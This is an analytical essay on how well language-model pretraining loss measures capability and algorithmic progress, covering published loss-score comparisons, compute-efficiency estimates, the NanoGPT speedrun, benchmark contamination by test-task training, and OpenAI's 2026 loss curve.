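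Ranking these seven models by loss gives almost the same order as ranking them by score (rank correlation −0.96). The only exception is the August model, which has both a lower loss and a lower score than Opus 5.5. However, the later models had newer post-training as well as better pretraining, so loss and score would tend to move together even if loss had little direct effect on score.

Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 offer a fairer comparison because they entered post-training in the same batch. Fable 5.2's loss is 0.006 lower, and it scores 2.0 points higher. This is the expected result if loss measures base model quality and the two models had much the same post-training. However, this is only one pair, and a two-point difference is small.

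The rise in score that accompanies a given fall in loss varies widely. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the score rose by 4.7 points while the loss fell by 0.002. Between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, the score rose by 2.8 points while the loss fell by 0.005, although the losses alone would have suggested that the second improvement was larger. Rounding accounts for some of the variation, since a published fall of 0.002 could be anything from 0.001 to 0.003. Even so, the score rose by at least 1.6 points per thousandth of a nat in the first case and at most 0.7 in the second.

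Loss may still be a better index of capability than training compute. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, used less than 10^26 operations. Kaplan argues that better methods have contributed so much to recent progress that loss reflects a model's ability far better than total training compute does.

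### Reasoning without written steps

One way to reduce the influence of post-training is to test models without letting them write out their reasoning. A reasoning model normally writes a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Reinforcement learning improves its answers in large part by making those steps longer and more effective. A model that has to answer immediately can use only its internal computation, as it does when predicting the next token in pretraining.

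Loss is a good guide to how much a model can do without writing out its steps. In a comparison OpenAI published in November 2026, models with lower loss could do more this way. The models had all been post-trained, so the correlation holds after post-training, at least when models can't write down their reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects this and other evidence and describes the correlation as strong.

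The finding helps to reconcile Pachocki's argument with Kaplan's examples. If o3 gained its advantage over GPT-4o mainly by writing better chains of thought, the two should perform much more alike when neither is allowed to use one. Their nearly equal losses would then reflect a real similarity, while the capability scores would reflect what o3 can do with a chain of thought.

Changing the architecture can weaken the relation between loss and capability. draganover notes that some designs improve a model's ability to reason without written steps, and that GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped Transformer. If GPT-6 Astra resembles the small looped models that Saunshi and colleagues trained, it may reason better than a standard model with the same loss.

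Reinforcement learning can't fully explain such a difference, because looping changes the base model itself. As with the small looped models, the average loss can't show whether the weights are responsible. Outsiders could find out only if OpenAI published losses on separate groups of tokens.

### Forecasting which abilities will appear

Lower loss usually accompanies greater ability, but knowing this isn't enough to predict which abilities a model will have at a particular loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, responded to OpenAI's curve by saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on its vertical axis. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the remark beside the list of models.

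GPT-3 prompted a similar dispute. In the online discussion *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, one participant estimated that ordinary progress would have reached GPT-3's level within a year or two anyway. Another replied that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity on the Penn Treebank. People were impressed by what they could get the model to do, which its perplexity on old newspaper text did not describe.

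Yudkowsky's objection limits the early warning that Pachocki hopes loss will provide. A sharp fall in loss may be a good reason to test a new model more thoroughly, but the developers must still decide what to test for. They cannot tell from the figure of 0.732 whether the model has become able to find flaws in software or better at remembering function names.

Forecasting works better for an ability that earlier models already have to some degree. Meta could predict Llama 3's score on school science questions by fitting a curve to results from weaker models. With a new ability, there may be no trend to fit. For example, some of Du and colleagues' models were still at chance on exams and word problems, and a researcher who had only those models would have seen no improvement to extrapolate.

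## Estimates of algorithmic progress that rest on loss

Researchers also measure how quickly training methods improve by comparing how much compute older and newer methods need to reach the same loss. An innovation counts here only if it lowers the average loss on the test text, so the estimated rate of progress depends on how often each token appears in that text.

### A rate of progress from published perplexities

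Ho and colleagues collected results for more than 400 models, mainly from about 200 published papers but also from their own tests. For 231 of these models, they had all the necessary information: perplexity on a test text, publication date, number of parameters and size of the training set. The test texts were WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles, and the Penn Treebank, which consists of newspaper articles. The team chose them because researchers had been testing models on them for many years.

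They then adapted the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues so that parameters and data go further each year:

L = A / (N · e^(g·t))^α + B / (D · e^(h·t))^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and t is the time in years since a reference date. The rates g and h describe how fast better methods increase the effective number of parameters and effective amount of data. If two models have the same N and D but appeared a year apart, any difference in their predicted loss comes from g and h, which represent algorithmic progress. Each test text has its own A and B, but the rates and exponents are the same for all three texts. Ho and colleagues left out the floor because they could not estimate it precisely from their data, and found that including it made little difference.

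Compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so the two rates add. The central estimates are about 0.06 a year for parameters and 0.90 for data, or 0.96 together. The compute needed to reach a given loss therefore falls by a factor of e^0.96, or 2.6, each year, which means it halves every 8.7 months. The headline figure, a median over many random resamples of the models, is 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3. This corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of 2.7 times a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.4.

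Only the total is reasonably certain. Neither rate on its own differs significantly from zero, because resamples that give a high value for one tend to give a low value for the other. The equation also cannot separate better training text from better use of the same text.

The rate also depends on the level of loss. As a check, Ho and colleagues directly examined how much compute later models needed to match three well-known ones. The compute needed halved every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM's level of loss, every 5.9 months for GPT-2's and every 6.9 months for Gopher's.

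Published perplexities are not fully comparable, since papers differ in how they split the text into tokens, how they clean it and how much preceding text the model sees. Ho and colleagues excluded non-standard tests but warn that researchers may have adopted more favourable tests over time. Allowing for vocabulary size barely changed their result, and the halving time was 8.0 months. They estimate very roughly that the yearly reduction in loss from longer contexts was 10 to 60 per cent as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress. They still consider their main result sound, because better algorithms lowered perplexity by about 10 per cent a year, equivalent to 0.105 nats of loss, which seems too much for changes in testing to explain.

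These caveats concern how accurately the perplexities measure prediction of the test texts, but the content of the texts also matters. The standard version of the Penn Treebank has a vocabulary of about 10,000 words, with one symbol replacing every number and another replacing every word outside the vocabulary. Learning arithmetic or rare names would therefore hardly improve a model's perplexity on it. WikiText-103 has a vocabulary of about 268,000 words and keeps its numbers, so perplexity on it can reflect knowledge of names and facts. But its text comes from an encyclopedia, which contains little program code and few worked calculations. An innovation that helped models write software would affect this estimate only if it also helped them predict prose.

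### Accounting for a 22,000-fold gain

Ho and colleagues extrapolated their results to a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. This total is very sensitive to the halving time. Halving every 8.4 months for nine years would give a gain of about 7,400-fold, while halving every 7.5 months would give about 22,000-fold. The researchers cautioned that they had not directly observed even a 10,000-fold gain in their data.

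In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reproduce this total, which they date to 2012–2023, by combining the gains from individual innovations. They trained small Transformers, replaced modern components with older ones, and measured how much more compute the models then needed to reach the same loss on held-out text. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 2.

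Gundlach and colleagues also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the leading earlier design, which reads a text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. All the changes together gave a gain of 7.9. Multiplying their separate gains would give 21.7, so the innovations partly overlap. From other studies, they took gains of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 1.68 for better tokenizers and at most 3 for better data, although they consider the last two highly uncertain. At small scale, everything together comes to less than 100, which leaves a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

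Their explanation is that some innovations save more compute in larger training runs. They trained models of several sizes, all with fewer than 30 million parameters, and found that the Transformer's loss fell faster with compute than the LSTM's. The Transformer's gain in compute efficiency was 7.9-fold at an easy loss target and 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolating to the compute in use in 2017 gives a gain of about 77-fold. By contrast, removing the improvements made to Transformers since 2017 hardly changed how fast the loss fell with compute.

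A second innovation whose benefit grows with scale is a better rule for dividing compute between parameters and data. Large models that followed an influential rule from 2020 were too big for the amount of text they were trained on, and Hoffmann and colleagues corrected the rule in 2022.

The innovations give a total gain of 3,360 when extrapolated to 2023 compute. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, the better rule for 3.7, and everything else for only 2.6. The total is still well short of 22,000, and it depends on extending trends from tiny models to very large ones. Part of the difference may come from an error in the original estimate. Gundlach and colleagues cite Whitfill (2025), who argues that models with better methods also tended to use more compute, and that correcting for this could reduce the estimate about tenfold.

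### Progress relative to what?

If an innovation saves more compute at larger scales, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method serves as the reference. Suppose the reducible loss is A · C^(−a) for an old design and B · C^(−b) for a new one, with b larger than a. To match a new model trained with compute C, the old design needs

C_old = (A/B)^(1/a) · C^(b/a)

The gain, C_old/C, therefore grows in proportion to C^(b/a − 1). Suppose b/a is 1.25 and the compute used for notable models grows 4.1-fold each year, an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite. If nobody invented anything after the switch, the gain over the old design would still rise by a factor of 4.1^0.25, or 1.42, every year, while progress measured against the new design would be zero.

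The distortion is small when researchers compare each method with a recent one. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months and concludes that the effect on their figures is slight. In the example above, three months of growth in compute would raise the gain by only about 9 per cent.

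Token frequency may be another reason why some gains appear only at scale. Wang, Yang and colleagues found that loss tends to fall on common tokens before rare ones, and on general web text before explicit reasoning and code. A model with a few million parameters may still be learning common phrases when it reaches the target loss. A method that made long arguments easier to learn would hardly help such a small model, but could help a much larger one that had already learned the phrases. Gundlach and colleagues report only average losses, so their results can't be used to tell how much token frequency contributes.

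### Racing to a fixed loss

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson and colleagues (2025) also measure the compute saved in reaching a target loss on held-out text. They distinguish innovations that help at any scale from those that need a lot of compute to pay off. Gundlach and colleagues report that Sanderson's team put the gain from rotary embeddings and layer normalisation, two standard parts of modern Transformers, at a factor of about 1.7. Sanderson's team estimate that switching from LSTMs to Transformers gave a 20- to 50-fold gain in training runs of around 10^19 operations.

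Held-out text for such experiments normally comes from the same source as the training text. This makes comparisons of architectures fair, but it means the experiments capture little of the progress that comes from better data. If one team trained on better-chosen text and tested on held-out text from the same source, its loss would no longer be comparable with other teams' losses.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition based on the same kind of measurement. Competitors try to train a small language model as quickly as possible to a loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a collection of web pages. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* traces the competition to a program that Andrej Karpathy wrote in early 2024 to train GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. That program took the equivalent of 45 minutes on eight H100 processors. Competitors had cut the time to 3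 minutes by January 2025 and to 2 minutes 20 seconds by that autumn, about 19 times as fast as Karpathy's program.

This figure measures time rather than arithmetic operations, so it is not a compute-equivalent gain of 19. Muon, a better method for updating the parameters, lets a model reach the target in fewer steps. Doing some of the arithmetic at lower precision makes each step faster without reducing the number of operations.

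A loss of 3.28 is a perplexity of about 27, which is far too high for a model that can solve multi-step problems, so the competition mostly rewards learning common patterns quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that the floor is 1.9 nats, which Gundlach and colleagues use for their own text, and the exponent is 0.15. Lowering the loss by 0.01 nats on the 90 per cent of tokens that are common text would then save about 6 of the 140 seconds. Lowering it by 0.1 nats on the 1 per cent that are reasoning steps would save less than 1 second.

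Competitors also have to use the same training data, so better data can't help them. Post-training and innovations that work only in large models can't help them either. The speedrun can show rapid progress in training small models on web text, but a method that made a large model much better at mathematics might not improve the record.

### Which way the estimates are biased

The direction of the bias depends on how much an innovation helps with each kind of token. Let kᵢ be the gain that researchers would measure if they looked only at the reducible loss on group i, and let sᵢ be the group's share of the total reducible loss. If the loss on every group falls with compute at the same exponent a, the overall gain k satisfies

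k^(−a) = Σ sᵢ · kᵢ^(−a)

So k is a kind of average of the gains on the groups, weighted by their shares of the reducible loss. It overstates progress in reasoning when the innovation helps less with reasoning than with the rest of the text, and understates it when the innovation helps more with reasoning.

In the invented text used earlier, reasoning steps are 1 per cent of the tokens. Each of these tokens has a reducible loss of 1.5 nats, and together they make up 5 per cent of the total reducible loss. Common text makes up 45 per cent, and names and facts make up 50 per cent.

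| Method | Gain measured on the whole text | Gain measured on reasoning steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the loss on common text by 3% | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Halve the loss on reasoning steps | 1.25 | about 1,500 |

The figure of 1,500 is so large because the reducible loss on reasoning steps falls to a third, which would otherwise take 3^(1/0.15) times as much compute, given an exponent of 0.15.

Better prediction of common text makes estimates based on loss overstate progress in reasoning. Controlled experiments show that a gain on frequent tokens can hide a lack of progress elsewhere. In Kim's experiment, a larger vocabulary lowered the overall loss even though the loss on the rarest words rose. Experiments also show that estimates based on loss can be too low. Stacking layers gave a 2-billion-parameter model a gain of less than 1.24 when measured by loss, but more than 5 when measured by word problems.

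Common text has plausibly biased the historical estimates, but nobody has demonstrated this. Ho and colleagues' data contain only average perplexities, so they can't be used to determine which tokens improved. Some of the improvement was probably in useful abilities. Ho and colleagues estimate a gain of 7.2 from the switch to Transformers, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. Arora and colleagues found that attention's advantage over gated convolutions came mostly from recalling earlier parts of the text. If attention had a similar advantage over LSTMs, much of the gain from Transformers went beyond better prediction of common phrases.

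Training on more code and mathematics can bias an estimate in either direction, depending on the test text. Replacing prose with code in the training data lowers the loss on code but can raise it on prose. A test on Wikipedia would therefore understate progress in programming, while a test on a company's own code would overstate general progress.

Experiments have shown that the training text affects how losses on different texts are related, but the size of the resulting bias is uncertain. It seems small among recent open-weight models, since Ivanov obtained much the same result from different kinds of text. Nobody has published such a comparison for OpenAI's models.

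Ho and colleagues' series may contain a related bias. Many of the early models were trained on the training portion of the same collection that supplied the test, whereas later models were trained on general web text. A million words of web text probably help less with predicting Wikipedia than a million words of Wikipedia do. If so, the later models look less efficient on this test than they were, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. This bias is unconfirmed because the published results don't separate the effect of the training text from that of the methods.

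**Post-training** makes a loss-based estimate too low as a measure of all progress. The base model's loss stays the same whatever developers do afterwards, so the estimate includes no gain from post-training. The bias is clearest here, because models with almost equal losses, such as GPT-4o and o3, can differ greatly in capability. The 2023 survey *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* found that most of the techniques it covered improved benchmark results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. Ho and colleagues explicitly limited their estimate to pretraining, so the omission is a problem only when others apply their 8.4-month halving time to AI as a whole.

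For progress in reasoning since 2012, the first bias would probably push the estimates up and the other two would push them down. There is no reason to expect them to cancel.

### Benchmarks and the opposite problem

Estimates from benchmarks can include the effects of post-training and give more weight to skills people care about. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale, using much the same method as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and estimates how quickly the compute needed to reach a given score falls. Its estimates of algorithmic progress are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. This is some evidence against a very large net bias in the loss-based estimates, but those estimates are so uncertain that quite different rates would be consistent with them.

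The benchmark results of Patel and Han imply a slower rate. If their 12.0-fold gain from better data and 3.7-fold gain from better models multiply, the total gain from 2019 to 2025 is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year, so the compute needed for a given score halved every 13 months. This is near the slow end of Ho and colleagues' interval. The runs were small, so they could have missed gains that appear only at scale. But the results show how much a test can leave out when everyone has to train on the same data, as in the speedrun.

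But a benchmark score can rise because developers have prepared a model for the kind of question the benchmark uses. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) studies this practice, called training on the test task. A developer might, for example, add many four-option exam questions to the training data because benchmarks often use that format. This is different from training on the test questions themselves, which would be cheating.

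One study compared base models released before and after November 2023. At the same pretraining compute, the newer models did better on the multiple-choice exam MMLU and the grade-school math problems in GSM8K. Their advantage vanished when the researchers trained every model on the same material for each task and tested it again. An estimate of algorithmic progress based on the original scores would have counted the newer models' earlier preparation for these tasks as greater efficiency.

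Pretraining methods may still have been improving. A year of progress at Ho and colleagues' rate is equivalent to using 2.7 times as much compute, which might add only a few points on these tests, and differences between models could easily hide a gain that small. Some of the preparation may also have taught the newer models useful mathematics. But the experiment shows that benchmark scores can overstate progress in general ability, just as loss can understate it by leaving out post-training.

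The same problem affects evidence that progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether a constant rate of progress or some kind of acceleration better predicted later results on four measures. Three showed strong evidence of acceleration: the Epoch Capabilities Index, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and the length of tasks that models can complete. After an initial jump, scores on these three measures rose about two to three times as fast among reasoning models as among other models.

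The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Epoch AI points out that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on this kind of setting, whereas the other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where programs can easily check the answers. The acceleration may therefore cover a narrower range of tasks than it appears to. WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change could also have gone undetected.

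### OpenAI's loss curve since early 2026

OpenAI's losses show a much sharper acceleration. Cotra and Denain of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with Cunningham to fit two straight lines to the losses Pachocki had published, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased model. The lines meet in February 2026, when the yearly fall in loss increases 7.1-fold, from 0.022 to 0.156 nats.

The factor of 7.1 is uncertain because few models came out after the break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, says that METR now gives a range of four to ten, depending on how it fits the trend. METR also thinks the loss of Anthropic's models fell faster in 2026, but this change is less clear, partly because their loss had not levelled off beforehand as OpenAI's had.

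*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the online forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation than the possibility that OpenAI's research suddenly became several times as productive. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026, it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. After solving its pretraining problems, the company could also use computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. gw estimates that five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, enough time for another large training run.

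gw does not claim that this is certainly what happened, but considers it the default explanation that others have to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out. It fits the timing well, though it relies partly on guesses about which models share a base. It also allows for real algorithmic progress. If two years of improvements reached the models at once, the improvements were genuine, but the curve dates them to 2026 instead of spreading them over the years when researchers made them. From GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by 0.143 nats in a little over two years, or roughly 0.06 a year. That is faster than the earlier trend but less than half as fast as the later one.

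Even a correctly dated fall in loss does not measure the rate of algorithmic progress, because it reflects both better methods and more compute. Converting the fall into compute also requires the loss floor, which nobody knows for OpenAI's code. The next table gives the factor by which compute would have to grow each year to lower the loss at each of the two rates without better methods. It assumes an exponent of 0.15 and two possible values for the reducible loss at the start of the year.

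| Period | Fall in loss per year | Factor if the reducible loss is 0.30 | Factor if the reducible loss is 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2026 | 0.022 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Since February 2026 | 0.156 | 130 | 7.4 |

The same measured fall could therefore be equivalent to 130 times as much compute if the reducible loss was 0.30, or only 7.4 times as much if it was 0.60. Suppose OpenAI's pretraining compute stayed level before 2026 and then grew fivefold in a year. With a reducible loss of 0.60, better methods would account for a 1.3-fold gain per year before the break and a gain of 7.4/5, or about 1.5-fold, after it. The loss would have fallen seven times as fast even though algorithmic progress had sped up only modestly. With a reducible loss of 0.30, better methods would account for a gain of about 27-fold after the break, an extraordinary acceleration. A larger share of code in the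 training data could also account for part of the fall.

Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index bends when the loss curve does. Techkoll reports that Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich offer a hypothesis to explain this in a METR research note from December 2026. They suggest that models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use long outputs. Benchmarks let models write at length, so better use of long outputs could have raised scores while the loss hardly moved. The balance between the two kinds of improvement may then have changed.

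OpenAI could separate algorithmic progress from the other causes by training models with its old and new methods at several levels of compute and testing them all on the same text. The horizontal distance between the two loss curves would give the compute-equivalent gain without guessing the loss floor. Training both sets of models on the same data would remove the effect of adding code. Reporting losses separately for different kinds of token would show whether the new methods had improved reasoning or mainly the prediction of common code.
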